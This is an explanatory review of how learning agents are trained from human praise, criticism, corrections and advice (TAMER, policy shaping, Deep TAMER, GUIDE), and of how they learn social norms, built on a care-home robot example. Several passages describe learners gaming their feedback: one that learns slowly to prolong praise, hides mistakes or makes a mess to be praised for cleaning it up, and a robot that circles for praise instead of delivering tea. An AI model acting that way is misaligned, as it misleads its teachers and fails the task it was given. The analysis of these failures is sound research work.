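# How agents learn from human guidance, and whether they can keep up with changing social norms

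## Teaching an agent, and what a social norm adds

An artificial agent is a program or robot that observes its situation and chooses actions. Some agents follow rules that a programmer wrote in advance. Others learn from a human teacher, who may praise or criticise what the agent did, show it how to do a job, correct it, pick the better of two attempts, or explain something in words. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, trace the idea of teaching machines this way to Alan Turing, who suggested in 1950 that a machine might learn English as a child does, with someone pointing at things and naming them. Most research since then has been about teaching agents to do tasks. Newer research examines whether an agent can also learn a group's social norms, the mostly unwritten rules about what people may and may not do, and whether it can keep up when those rules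 change.

A robot that has just arrived in the shared kitchen of a care home must learn the task of serving drinks, which means filling the cup, carrying it without spilling and setting it down within reach. It must also learn what each resident likes; Ruth, for example, takes her tea without milk. Finally, it must learn some norms that are not posted on the wall. Nobody crosses in front of the television during the afternoon programme, and the residents who have lived there longest get their tea first. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a new member of staff in the same position, who has to learn from corrections and disapproving looks where to walk, when to change the channel and how residents line up for snacks.

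### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is the standard mathematical account of learning by trial and error, and most methods for learning from people borrow its terms. The *state* is whatever in the current situation matters for the next decision, such as where a robot stands, what it holds, and who is waiting. An *action* is something the robot can do next, such as moving a step or putting down a cup. The *policy* is the robot's rule for choosing an action in each state. The *reward* is a number the robot receives after an action, and learning means changing the policy to increase the total reward over time.

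Suppose the robot's designer sets a reward of 1 for putting a cup in front of Ruth and −0.04 for every move on the way. *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, by Thomaz and Breazeal, used this small penalty per move for a simulated cook learning to bake a cake. The direct route to Ruth, which passes in front of the television, takes five moves and earns 1 − 0.20 = 0.80. A detour behind the armchairs takes nine moves and earns 0.64. A robot that tries both often enough will settle on the direct route.

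How does it find this out from single steps? A common algorithm, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of how much reward will follow from taking action a in state s. After each step it adjusts the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in that state. The learning rate α sets how far one experience shifts the estimate, and the discount factor γ makes later reward count for less than immediate reward. Thomaz and Breazeal used α = 0.3 and γ = 0.75. With those values and all estimates starting at zero, one successful delivery raises the estimate for putting down the cup from 0 to 0.3. The estimate for the move just before it drops to −0.012, because that move has so far brought only the step charge. On the second delivery, the estimate for that move rises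 to about 0.047, because it now leads to a state where an action has a positive estimate. With each delivery, credit spreads further back along the route.

All of this assumes that somebody wrote the reward down. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* that designers usually supply a stationary reward, meaning one that stays the same over time. But the manufacturer doesn't know Ruth. When a manufacturer ships one machine to many households with different wishes, or cannot foresee the situations the machine will face, the people around the machine have to supply what the designer could not.

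### What a teacher can offer

Zhang and colleagues compare the teacher to a sports coach, who often cannot perform at the athlete's level but can still tell a good performance from a bad one. *Evaluative feedback* is appealing because it needs only this ability to judge. The teacher rates what the agent did without saying what to do instead. A *comparison* is also an evaluation, of two behaviours side by side. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that a *correction* demands more of the teacher, who has to imagine a better behaviour and then show or describe it. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines a correction as an improvement on one particular attempt, and a *demonstration* as a standalone example to imitate. *Advice* ordinarily means telling the agent what to do before it acts, but Najar and Chetouani use the word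 for every signal that a teacher can give without performing the task, including praise.

| Guidance | What it tells the agent | What it costs the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluative feedback ("well done") | How good or bad the behaviour was | Little per signal, but someone has to watch |
| Correction (moving the cup closer to Ruth) | What it should have done in this case | Thinking of the better behaviour, then showing or describing it |
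| Demonstration (guiding the arm through a pour) | One whole way of doing the task | Skill, physical effort and attention to many things at once |
| Advice ("ask before you add milk") | What to do or avoid next time | A few words, sometimes at exactly the right moment |
| Comparison (choosing between two deliveries) | Which of two behaviours the teacher prefers | Watching both; little per choice, but there may be many |

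The effort teaching takes matters because a tired or overloaded teacher teaches worse. Koppol, Admoni and Simmons, in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, found that mental load and ease of use differ significantly between kinds of teaching. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, treat comparisons as the low-effort choice and argue that asking for more demonstrations puts the burden back on a person who has already had trouble giving them. Some planning algorithms account for differences in effort from the start. *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (2025) weights a comparison at 20 units and teaching a skill at between 50 and 200, depending on how practised the teacher is, though these values are assumed rather than measured.

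Comparisons are not always the easier way to give guidance, however, because the total effort depends on how many the robot needs. Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, asked ten adults with paralysis how fast a kitchen robot should move, how close it should come to them, and how often it should announce itself. Covering every pair of settings would have taken 153 comparisons. Participants completed about 41 before the half-hour limit, and the work badly fatigued them. Commenting freely in speech or text took a little over six minutes on average. The sample was small and participants were judging videos, but they are close to the people a care-home robot would serve.

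Even a signal that takes a person effort to give may leave things out. Merker and colleagues observe that a person demonstrating a task cannot attend to all of it at once. A carer guiding the robot's arm may take great care to keep the cup level and ignore how close the arm comes to Ruth's face. The recording is then good evidence of how to hold the cup but misleading evidence of how close the arm should come to her face.

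### What the teacher would like

Thomaz and Breazeal developed a general position from such problems, which they called *socially guided machine learning*. They held that people will teach machines through a social and collaborative process, and will expect the machines to learn socially too. Engineers should therefore evaluate the teacher and learner as a pair, ask how people want to teach before designing the controls, and let the learner show what it is unsure about. Their simulated cook, for example, looks at each object it might use next, so a long hesitation shows uncertainty and gives the teacher time to step in. When they published, this was more a research programme than a finding. They had watched 18 people train the original cook and found that people's teaching habits did not fit the standard algorithm, but they were still testing the redesigned cook.

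Cederborg (2017), in *Artificial learners adopting normative conventions from human teachers*, considers a learner that tries to work out what a teacher would like it to do. On this view, every learning algorithm rests on an interpretation of the teacher, whether or not its designer noticed making one. "Imitate the teacher's actions" is one such interpretation, and it fails when the teacher eats candy in front of the television, because the teacher probably does not want a robot that eats candy, and is even less likely to want one that finds a more efficient way to damage teeth.

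"Collect as much praise as possible" is also an interpretation. Cederborg tests it by imagining that the learner succeeds through a trick. If a teacher gives more praise than criticism and stops once the learner has learned the lesson, the learner can collect more praise by learning slowly. It could also hide its mistakes, or secretly make a mess and earn praise for cleaning it up. A designer who is pleased by these results wanted a machine that collects praise, but one who is dismayed had mistaken praise for the thing it was evidence of. Cederborg concedes that no model of a human teacher will be fully accurate, but some are less wrong than others, and experiments with real teachers can help identify them.

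His survey concerns a learner with a single human teacher, which covers only part of what happens in the care home. Ruth can teach an agent how she likes her tea, but no single person has the authority to teach it how to handle the shared television. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the usual techniques for aligning AI systems with human wishes on the same grounds. They fit a system to individuals, or to some aggregate of individuals, and group dynamics are different from both.

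### What a social norm is

A social norm is a shared classification of behaviour as permitted or not, which people uphold by reacting to violations. A reaction that marks behaviour as a violation is a *sanction*, and it can be very slight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) lists disapproving body language, open criticism, gossip, ostracism and, in extreme cases, physical violence.

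In *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019) argue that an instruction is a norm only if enough people in the community follow it and enough of them demand that others follow it. Taking milk in coffee is a widespread preference because many people do it but nobody insists that others do. Queueing for the coffee is a norm because people also expect it of each other. A robot that only counted what residents do would treat the two alike.

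The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes a related distinction, drawn by the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, between two kinds of belief. *Empirical expectations* are beliefs about what others will do, and *normative expectations* are beliefs about what others think one ought to do. On her account, people follow a norm because they hold both, though their private opinion of it may be quite different. The entry cites a survey in which every landlord said they would rent to an unmarried couple but guessed that only half of other landlords would. Similarly, each resident might not mind people walking past the television but believe that everyone else does. If the robot asked each of them "do you mind?", it would learn their own preferences correctly but be misled about the norm.

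Norms also differ from written rules because they have no author and nobody can simply amend them. If a notice by the sink tells residents to wash their hands, the manager can replace it tomorrow. A written rule may also be a norm, as when residents scold people who ignore the notice, or it may not be, as when no one has looked at the notice for years.

Li and colleagues include sanctions in the definition of a social norm, but Malle and colleagues leave them out because some communities may never have needed to punish anyone to keep a norm going. That seems right about human communities. But a learning agent can often tell a norm from a habit only by how people react when someone breaks it, and if nobody ever breaks the norm, the agent will see no reactions.

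### Why a norm is harder to learn than a task

When the robot fails at its task, the failure is usually visible, as when it spills the tea. But it can break a norm and still serve the tea correctly. In *NormGym*, a simulated community with a hidden norm, Li and colleagues deliberately keep every forbidden move physically possible. *NormAct* (2026), which tests whether robots respect unspoken norms, uses ordinary goals that an agent can reach by acceptable or unacceptable means. Reaching the goal therefore does not show whether the agent behaved properly.

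*NormGym* models this by subtracting a penalty λ from the newcomer's task reward on each step where the community sanctions it. With a penalty of 0.5, the care-home robot's direct route falls from 0.80 to 0.30, and the detour, at 0.64, becomes the better choice. The calculation is easy when the sanction arrives immediately, as a number attached to the right move. In a living room, the robot may hear only a resident's sigh and have to work out whether it was about the crossing, the noise of the wheels or the late tea. Wynn and colleagues stress that human sanctions are often silence, avoidance or a withdrawal of cooperation, and that these rarely indicate which rule the offender broke.

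Other kinds of evidence also have gaps. Malle and colleagues list four kinds: explicit instruction, patterns of behaviour, the consequences of behaviour, and approval or disapproval. People seldom state their norms aloud. Watching them helps with norms that require an action, but someone who obeys a prohibition typically does nothing an observer could see. Approval is also scarce, since people are rarely praised for things like standing in line. A learner meets disapproval only when it violates a norm or sees someone else do so, and violations are rarer in better-behaved communities.

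A learner can't always fill these gaps by reasoning about what a rule is for, because many norms have no purpose it could recognise. Researchers call norms "silly rules" when their content makes no difference to anyone's material welfare, as with many rules of dress and greeting, and people enforce these as seriously as the rules that prevent harm. Serving tea in order of length of residence might once have settled a quarrel, or it might have no reason behind it. A learner could not work out this order from general knowledge of good manners, which could well lead it to serve the frailest first.

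The staff can't rely on instruction alone to teach the robot, because instructions always leave the context underspecified. "Don't walk in front of the television", for example, leaves open whether the rule holds during the advertisements, or when someone has fallen. When Malle and colleagues asked people which norms applied in various everyday scenes, 95% of the prescriptions people gave were specific to the scene. The researchers recommend starting an agent with a stock of norms and letting it learn the rest from instruction, observation and people's reactions.

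A changing norm adds a further difficulty, because a reaction that was good evidence in the spring may concern a rule that the residents have since dropped. The robot then has to work out whether the rule changed or whether it misread the rule in the first place, and a learner that assumes the reward never changes cannot represent that distinction.

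## Training an agent with praise and criticism

Suppose a carer follows the care-home robot around with two buttons, one for good and one for bad. The robot has to learn a policy from a few hundred presses. It could treat each press as a reward of +1 or −1 and apply Q-learning. *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008) takes a different approach, and much of the later work on praise and criticism either builds on it or disputes it.

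Knox and Stone started from the idea that a person can judge an action by where it will lead. When a robot is rewarded for delivering tea, it takes many deliveries for credit to reach the earlier actions. A carer who sees the robot set off in front of the television already knows where that leads and can object at once. Knox and Stone therefore treat praise or criticism as a judgment of the action that already accounts for its later consequences. If they are right, the agent doesn't need to add up future reward. It only has to predict what the person would think of each action, and predicting a number from labelled examples is *supervised learning*, one of the best understood problems in machine learning.

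### How TAMER works

The name stands for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. Write H(s, a) for the person's verdict on action a in state s, and Ĥ(s, a) for the agent's current estimate of that verdict. At each step the agent computes Ĥ for every action open to it and takes the action with the highest value. If the person then presses a button worth h, the agent moves its estimate towards h:

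Ĥ(s, a) ← Ĥ(s, a) + α [ h − Ĥ(s, a) ]

This is the Q-learning update with the discount factor set to zero and the person's press used as the reward. When the person presses nothing, the agent does not change its estimate, because they may have looked away or may have stopped teaching once they were satisfied.

In this example, the learning rate α is 0.3 and the estimates for both of the robot's routes to Ruth start at zero. The robot happens to cross in front of the television, the carer presses "bad" (−1), and the estimate for crossing falls to −0.3. The detour, still at zero, now has the higher estimate, so the robot takes it next time. One "good" raises the detour to 0.3 and a second raises it to 0.51. The robot didn't need to try actions at random, because criticism of one action was enough to make it try the other. Knox and Stone found this sufficient in their tasks, but the robot won't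 discover a third route that the carer has never thought of if the detour already earns approval.

A real agent cannot keep a separate number for every situation. Instead, it describes each state and action by a list of features and learns a weight for each feature, so that feedback in one situation carries over to similar ones. The features have to describe the action as well as the state. In *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009) report that a version that scored states alone produced no appreciable learning. They explain this by saying that the person would have to rank all the states correctly, whereas feedback on actions only has to make the best action score highest in each state.

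### Which action was the press about?

A robot that makes several decisions a second has usually moved on by the time the carer's finger reaches the button. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, dealt with this by asking how likely it is that the press referred to each of the last few steps. They assumed a probability distribution f over human reaction delays. A step that began t₁ seconds before the press and ended t₀ seconds before it receives the credit

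c = ∫ f(x) dx, taken from t₀ to t₁

and the credits for all recent steps add up to one.

One of their test tasks was Mountain Car, in which a simulated car has to rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to climb out. The car acted about every 150 milliseconds, and they treated all delays between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds as equally likely. This gives the following credits.

| When the step took place (seconds before the press) | Part of the step inside the 0.2–0.6 window | Credit |
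|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.15 | none | 0 |
| 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.10 of 0.40 seconds | 0.25 |
| 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.15 of 0.40 seconds | 0.375 |
| 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.15 of 0.40 seconds | 0.375 |

The agent compares the value of the press with its credit-weighted prediction for the whole window, then divides the correction among the steps in the same proportions. If all its estimates are zero, the steps share no features, and α is again 0.3, then one "bad" lowers the estimates for the two oldest steps by about 0.11 each and the next by 0.075, and leaves the most recent unchanged. Some of the lowered estimates will be for steps the trainer did not object to. Over many presses this error should matter less, because the move the trainer dislikes keeps appearing in the window while the steps around it vary.

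The method depends on assuming the right delay between an event and the trainer's feedback. Knox, Fasel and Stone proposed a humped curve (a gamma distribution) modelled on a psychology experiment in which people searched a display and pressed a button. It gives less than 2% of the credit to anything that happened more than two seconds before the feedback. That suits a trainer who reacts to a movement, but not one who waits for the result. In *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017), people trained an agent on a bowling video game, and most of them held back their feedback until they saw how many pins fell, two to four seconds after the throw. A flat distribution reaching back four seconds produced better agents than the humped curve, though each group had only eight or nine trainers. The carer might react to the robot's crossing within half a second, or might wait to see whether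 anybody minds, and no single curve fits both.

### Sixty-six lines of Tetris

The main early evidence for TAMER comes from Tetris, a game in which pieces fall onto a board and the player clears lines by filling them. The agent chose where each piece should land, and represented the effect of a placement as changes in 22 numerical features, such as column heights and the number of holes. Nine people trained it: five were well versed in artificial intelligence and four had no background in computer science. They were not told about the features or the learning method, and each practised on two agents before training the one whose results were counted.

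By their third game, the agents cleared 65.89 lines on average. Of the self-taught learners Knox and Stone list for comparison, the best had reached 5 lines by then, and three had not begun to improve. But those methods eventually cleared far more lines. Policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it, peaked at 3,183 lines after 1,500 games, and a genetic algorithm reached 586,103 lines after 3,000 games.

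TAMER learned quickly but levelled off at a low score, and even its early advantage needs some qualification. An early form of one rival cleared about 42 lines by its third game, though its designers rejected it because it had lost what it learned by the fifth. Knox and Stone also report policy iteration inconsistently. In their table it takes 1,500 games to reach its peak, but in their text it clears several thousand lines after about 50, starting from hand-set weights that already cleared about 30 lines a game. Counting games leaves out the trainers' time, including the practice runs. TAMER's early speed still matters, because an agent that plays decently after three games is useful wherever failures have serious consequences.

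The agent's low peak performance is harder to explain. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the fifth game because they thought the agent could not get any better. Knox and Stone suspected that the limit came more from the agent than from the trainers. They suggested that its fixed learning rate might be partly responsible, and that its 22 weighted features may be able to represent an excellent policy but not a person's judgments. They did not test either explanation.

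The results in Mountain Car were similar but less dramatic. Agents trained by 19 people did better over the first five attempts than a conventional learner tuned for performance over 20 attempts, and about as well after that. The five worst trainers' agents did somewhat worse than the conventional learner. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

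### Feedback as evidence about the right action

TAMER has the agent predict how much approval an action will earn. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, published in 2013, proposed that the agent should instead use the labels to work out which action is right. Their algorithm, Advise, treats every "right" or "wrong" as a report from a witness who is sometimes mistaken. Let C be the chance that a label is correct, and let D be the number of approvals minus the number of disapprovals that an action has received in a given state. The probability that the action is optimal is then

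Pr(optimal) = C^D / ( C^D + (1 − C)^D )

The formula applies Bayes' rule, starting from even odds that the action is right. An approval is C/(1 − C) times as likely when the action is right as when it is wrong, so each approval multiplies the odds by that factor and each disapproval divides them by it. Equal numbers of approvals and disapprovals cancel, so only the difference D matters.

When C = 0.8, each net approval multiplies the odds by 4. One net approval gives odds of 4 to 1, or a probability of 0.80. Two give 16 to 1, or 0.94, and three give 64 to 1, or about 0.985. One net disapproval gives a probability of 0.20. The same labels provide much less evidence when the teacher is less reliable. At C = 0.55, it takes seven net approvals to reach 0.80, and at C = 0.5 the labels provide no information.

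These figures depend on each label being an independent test of the teacher's judgement, which is doubtful. A carer who wrongly believes the robot should leave the cup at the edge of the table will approve every time it does so. Three approvals from one person are then closer to one piece of evidence than to three, so 0.985 is too high.

Advise also learns from task reward, and multiplies the probabilities it gets from reward and feedback. Suppose the robot's own experience gives the direct route a 70% chance of being best and the detour 30%. The carer has objected twice to the direct route (D = −2, probability 0.059) and has not commented on the detour (D = 0, probability 0.5). The products are 0.041 for the direct route and 0.150 for the detour. Scaling them to add up to one gives the detour a 78% chance of being best.

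Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. They used a simulated teacher so that they could vary how often it gave feedback and how often the feedback was correct. They scored the benefit on a scale from 0, the performance of an agent learning without feedback, to 1, the most reward available. When the teacher labelled every action correctly, Advise scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, while adding the feedback to the task reward scored 0.54 and 0.11. When the teacher labelled half the actions and 80% of those labels were correct, Advise was ahead in Frogger, but in Pac-Man it scored 0.13, behind a method called action biasing at 0.25.

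Advise's clearer advantage was that it needed less tuning. The competing methods had settings for how much feedback should count and how quickly its influence should fade. On a larger Frogger board with the old settings, those methods gained almost nothing from the teacher, while Advise still gained. Its only setting is the estimate of C, which describes the teacher and does not depend on the size of the board. The agent made too little use of good feedback when this estimate was too low. An overestimate happened to help in these games, but it can make the agent stick with a wrong action when feedback is rare.

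A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the work, objected that counting labels still converts feedback into values. This is true in the sense that D is a number, but D enters the calculation only as evidence, through C, so nobody has to decide how many points of task reward an approval is worth.

Human teachers did better than the simulation suggested. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, had 26 volunteers judge the moves in recorded Pac-Man games and set C to 0.7. On one board, learners averaged 426 points over 1,000 games with no teacher, 444 with a simulated teacher and 462 with human labels. On another, the averages were 354, 372 and 413. The simulated teacher knew one winning strategy and marked every departure from it as wrong, while people recognised several ways to win. But the recordings paused after each move, so it was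 always clear which move a label was about, and the learner did not change while the volunteers were judging it.

### When the agent also has a task reward

In the Tetris experiments, the agent learned only from human feedback. The care-home robot may also get a task reward for reaching Ruth, in which case its designer has to decide how to combine the reward with the feedback.

Adding the feedback to the reward is the simplest choice, because any reinforcement learning algorithm can use the result. Zhang and colleagues describe a system that treated presses as rewards of +0.5 and −0.5 and learned useful policies, although quality fell when the trainer was inconsistent. Knox, Fasel and Stone object that adding the two loses information. A person's verdict already takes future consequences into account, unlike a task reward, but the agent can't treat them differently once they are combined.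 Somebody also has to decide how heavily to weight the feedback against the task reward, probably afresh for each task and trainer. If the weight is too high, the agent can end up going round in circles to collect praise.

Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, tried several ways of using a finished TAMER model to help an agent that was learning from task reward, and the combinations outperformed either source alone. Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, then compared the four most promising ones on Mountain Car and on balancing a pole on a cart. Each has a weight β for the person's influence:

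- *Reward shaping* adds βĤ(s, a) to the task reward.
- *Q augmentation* adds βĤ(s, a) to the agent's value estimates, both when it learns and when it chooses.
- *Action biasing* adds βĤ(s, a) only at the moment of choosing, and leaves the agent's own estimates untouched.
- *Control sharing* lets the TAMER model pick the action with probability β, and otherwise lets the agent pick.

Only action biasing and control sharing beat both the pure TAMER agent and the pure reward learner on both tasks, in total reward and in final performance. Reward shaping, even at its best setting, made no significant difference to pole balancing. Methods did better the more directly they steered the agent's choice of action and the less they altered its learning from reward. The evidence comes from two simple control tasks and feedback models from very few trainers, one of whom was an author. But Griffith and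 colleagues' results also favour keeping feedback out of the reward.

| What a press is taken to be | What speaks for it when there is a task reward | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Works with any reinforcement learning algorithm; an objection becomes part of what the agent is trying to achieve | Needs an exchange rate; can reward going in circles |
| A sample of approval, to model and maximise (TAMER) | Fast start; the model can steer choices and leave the task reward intact | Used alone, it ignores the task reward; used as a guide, it needs a weight β |
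| Evidence about which action is right (policy shaping) | One setting with a plain meaning; more labels automatically count for more | Assumes that the teacher and the task reward agree about what is best |

In the experiments behind this advice, Knox and Stone let the task reward alone define good behaviour, an assumption that matters a good deal for social norms. They treated the person's feedback as a hint about how to earn that reward, so they let β shrink as the agent gained experience. For the robot, crossing is worth 0.80 and the detour 0.64, while Ĥ is −1 for crossing and 0 for the detour. Under action biasing with β = 0.5, crossing scores 0.30, so the robot takes the detour. Once β falls below 0.16, the robot crosses in front of the television again.

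That result would be correct if the carer had been wrong about the quickest way to Ruth, but the carer was objecting to something the task reward leaves out, which the robot can't learn from any amount of experience with that reward. Policy shaping has the same weakness. When the robot's own experience makes it 99% sure that the direct route earns more, the two objections lower that only to about 92%. Feedback like the carer's belongs in the objective, as reward or as a lasting penalty, despite the trouble with exchange rates. The experiments that support keeping feedback out of the reward apply to advice about a task whose reward is already right.

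### Learning from images

The Tetris agent relied on 22 features that researchers had chosen by hand, but a robot with a camera has no such list. Deep TAMER, by Warnell and colleagues, extends TAMER to raw images by replacing the weighted features with a neural network. The network is hard to train because its inputs are large and human feedback is limited. Two successive screens of the bowling game contain 51,200 pixel values, while a person gives feedback with perhaps a thousand presses in 15 minutes.

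The researchers made the problem smaller before any teaching began. Using images from random play, they trained a network to compress each pair of screens into 100 numbers and rebuild the screens from them. This needed no human labels, and it left only a small network to adjust using the trainer's feedback. They also stored each piece of feedback with the actions it might have referred to, and trained on it repeatedly. People gave feedback about once every 25 time steps, while the agent updated its model from stored feedback every 10.

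Nine people each played two games of bowling, practised training for ten minutes, and then trained a new agent for fifteen. Six of them trained an agent that bowled better than they did. On average, the agents beat their trainers' scores after seven minutes and a professional game tester's score after fifteen. The original TAMER, which used a linear model, learned nothing useful from the same images. The leading reward-based algorithms of the time failed at this game even after 50 to 100 million steps.

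This result is relevant to the agent's limited performance in Tetris, because here the trainers' own skill did not limit the agent. But bowling suits this kind of teaching unusually well, because each throw has a visible result within seconds, while the game's own reward is too sparse for ordinary learning agents to get started. Warnell and colleagues tested no other game, and the fifteen-minute figure does not include the earlier training on images.

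*Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, by Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz, extends policy shaping in a similar way. It replaces the count of labels for each state with a network that estimates whether an action is actually right, treating each "right" or "wrong" label as noisy evidence. Averaged over several settings, the method matched or beat the alternatives, but these results come only from simulation.

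### Real-time training since 2024

In more recent systems, the trainer scores the agent continuously. In *GUIDE* (2024), the trainer moves a mouse up and down over a window while watching the agent, and the pointer's position sets a score at every time step. Because the scores are continuous, *GUIDE* replaces the distribution of reaction delays with one constant delay. This is far simpler than dividing credit among earlier actions, and it is reasonable if people track the agent steadily, but it would match scores to the wrong moment for anyone who waits to see an action's result before judging it.

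*GUIDE* also uses feedback directly as reward. This method did worst in the earlier comparisons, but *GUIDE* performed well with it on demanding visual tasks, so the earlier results may not apply to every kind of feedback. A score at every step gives a reinforcement learner much more information than an occasional button press. But scoring every step is tiring, so *GUIDE* trains a model to predict the person's scores and uses its predictions once the person has left.

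*Pref-GUIDE* (2025), which builds on the same system, reports two remaining weaknesses. Agents did much better with some trainers than others, and the more effective trainers had stronger cognitive skills of certain kinds. The fitted model also treated scores as if trainers' criteria stayed constant, although they shift during a session. *Pref-GUIDE* therefore converts the scores into comparisons between moments close together in time. It never compares a 0.6 from the first minute with a 0.4 from the tenth, so a trainer who has merely become stricter doesn't teach the agent that its early behaviour was better. The conversion still relies on the trainer applying one standard within each short window.

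## What people mean when they give feedback

A carer who presses "good" as the robot turns towards the armchairs may be approving the turn, encouraging the robot to keep going, or showing it where to go next. TAMER and policy shaping both treat the press as a judgment of what the robot has just done. Experiments with human teachers show that this is often right, but that people also use the button for other purposes. A carer may also press "bad" for a move that was previously "good", only because the robot has improved since then.

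### The kitchen game

*Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006) gives the full account of the experiment with the simulated cook. Eighteen people had to teach the cook to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them, tip the batter into a tray and put the tray in the oven. The cook could turn left or right, pick an object up, put it down, or use it on another object. This small kitchen has about 10,000 possible states. Reaching a disaster state, such as eggs in the oven, gave the cook a reward of −1 and restarted the attempt. The participants' experience with machine learning varied widely and averaged 3.7 on a seven-point scale. They trained the cook for as long as they liked. The experimenter then tested the cook on its own and paid them between $5 and $10, depending on how much of the job it finished.

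Participants taught by dragging the mouse up to make a green bar or down to make a red one. Releasing the button sent a value between −1 and +1. They could attach this message to an object by clicking on the object as they did this. The instructions described the messages as feedback and said that participants could not tell the cook what to do. The researchers included the object clicks only to see what people had in mind. The learning algorithm, ordinary Q-learning, ignored the clicks and treated every message as reward.

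All but one of the participants taught the cook successfully, though much of what they sent was not feedback on its last action, as the algorithm assumed it was. Object clicks that judged the last action should have landed on the object the cook had just used, but for eight people, fewer than half of the clicks did. The clearest evidence was praise for the bowl or tray while it was empty on the shelf. No useful step in the recipe leaves either one there, so the praise can only mean "pick that up". Fifteen of the 18 participants gave such praise, and Q-learning credited it to whatever the cook had done before.

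People also praised more than they criticised. On average, 69.8% of their messages were positive, and most participants praised more even in the first quarter of training, when the cook was still doing most things wrong. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people may have felt a learner needs encouragement, or may have stopped criticising the cook because it did not visibly react.

Finally, people changed how they taught. Feedback increased over the first three quarters of the session, although the researchers had expected it to tail off as participants got used to the game. By then, many people were sending about one message per action. In interviews, participants said they had realised their messages were helping. Many also stopped clicking on objects because they had correctly worked out that it made no difference. A software fault cut four sessions short, so some of these analyses cover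 only 13 people.

Thomaz and Breazeal then gave the cook a separate channel for guidance. The cook paused before each action, and the teacher could right-click an object to draw a yellow square around it. The cook then chose only among actions that involved that object. Feedback still came after the action and updated the value estimates. Because guidance had its own channel, a hint about the next move no longer counted as praise for the last one. The group tested modified versions of the game with about 200 people and found that guidance improved the cook's learning. Adding a separate button for encouragement also made teachers less likely to use the feedback channel for it. However, a learner that follows hints explores less and picks up a narrower range of skills.

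People may be better at advising than at judging. In *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2022) had ten novices rate an agent's last action and ten others recommend its next one. The advisers were more accurate, kept helping for longer and gave more advice per attempt. With groups this small, the result is only suggestive.

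### Going round in circles for praise

A teacher who praises generously can cause a peculiar failure in a learner that accumulates reward. Suppose the carer responds to the care-home robot's moves like this:

| Move | Carer's response | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| From the kitchen hatch to the armchairs | Praise | +0.5 |
| Along behind the armchairs | Praise | +0.5 |
| Out in front of the television | Criticism | −0.5 |
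| Out of the way again, back to the hatch | Praise | +0.5 |

Each response is sensible by itself. After the second move, the robot could instead hand Ruth her tea, which earns +1 and ends the session. Going straight to Ruth therefore earns 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 = 2. But the four moves in the table return the robot to where it started with a net reward of 1, so one lap before the delivery raises the total to 3, and ten laps raise it to 12. If the session has no time limit, the robot has no reason to deliver the tea.

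Discounting is one remedy. With a discount factor γ, circling forever is worth

(0.5 + 0.5γ − 0.5γ² + 0.5γ³) / (1 − γ⁴)

and going straight to Ruth is worth 0.5 + 0.5γ + γ². At γ = 0.9, circling is worth 2.64 and delivering 1.76, so the robot circles. At γ = 0.75, the value used for the simulated cook, circling is worth only 1.18 and delivering 1.44. The changeover comes between 0.82 and 0.83. Unfortunately, a low discount factor also makes the robot short-sighted about everything else. At 0.75, a reward of 1 that is ten steps away counts for less than 0.06.

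The carer could also change the rewards, by criticising the third move three times as hard or by no longer praising the intermediate steps. More generally, no loop can produce a net reward if the feedback measures progress, so that going back loses exactly as much reward as going forward gained. Cederborg sees little reason to expect people's feedback to work this way, even when they care only about the final result.

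The other remedy is to stop adding up the praise. If the robot takes each "good" to mean "that was the right move from there", it learns to go from the hatch to the armchairs, continue behind them, and stay away from the television. It gains nothing from being praised again for the same move, so it delivers the tea.

### Reinforcement or communication?

Ho, Littman and colleagues saw in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015) that these loops could reveal what teachers expect of a learner. A teacher who thinks that a dog works for treats has to avoid rewarding it for walking in circles, but one who uses treats to tell the dog that it did the right thing doesn't need to worry about this. Ho, Cushman and colleagues extended the work in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019).

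In their first experiment, 39 people helped train virtual dogs to reach a house by a path without entering the garden. The yard had nine tiles and 24 possible moves, and a different dog made each move. After every move, the participant responded using a slider that ran from an electric shock through scolding, doing nothing and praise to a few treats. Thirty-six of the 39 gave responses that would reward a dog for going in a circle. With each move scored from −1 to +1, one six-move loop through the garden earned an average total of 1.20.

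Most of these people thought that a dog would put up with two scoldings for the sake of later praise. When Ho and colleagues asked them, 35 of the 39 said that a dog would prefer two scoldings and four praises to nothing at all. The result did not depend on the kind of reward. When the slider offered only physical responses, such as taps and biscuits, 36 of 40 people created a loop, and 35 of 40 did when it offered only spoken responses.

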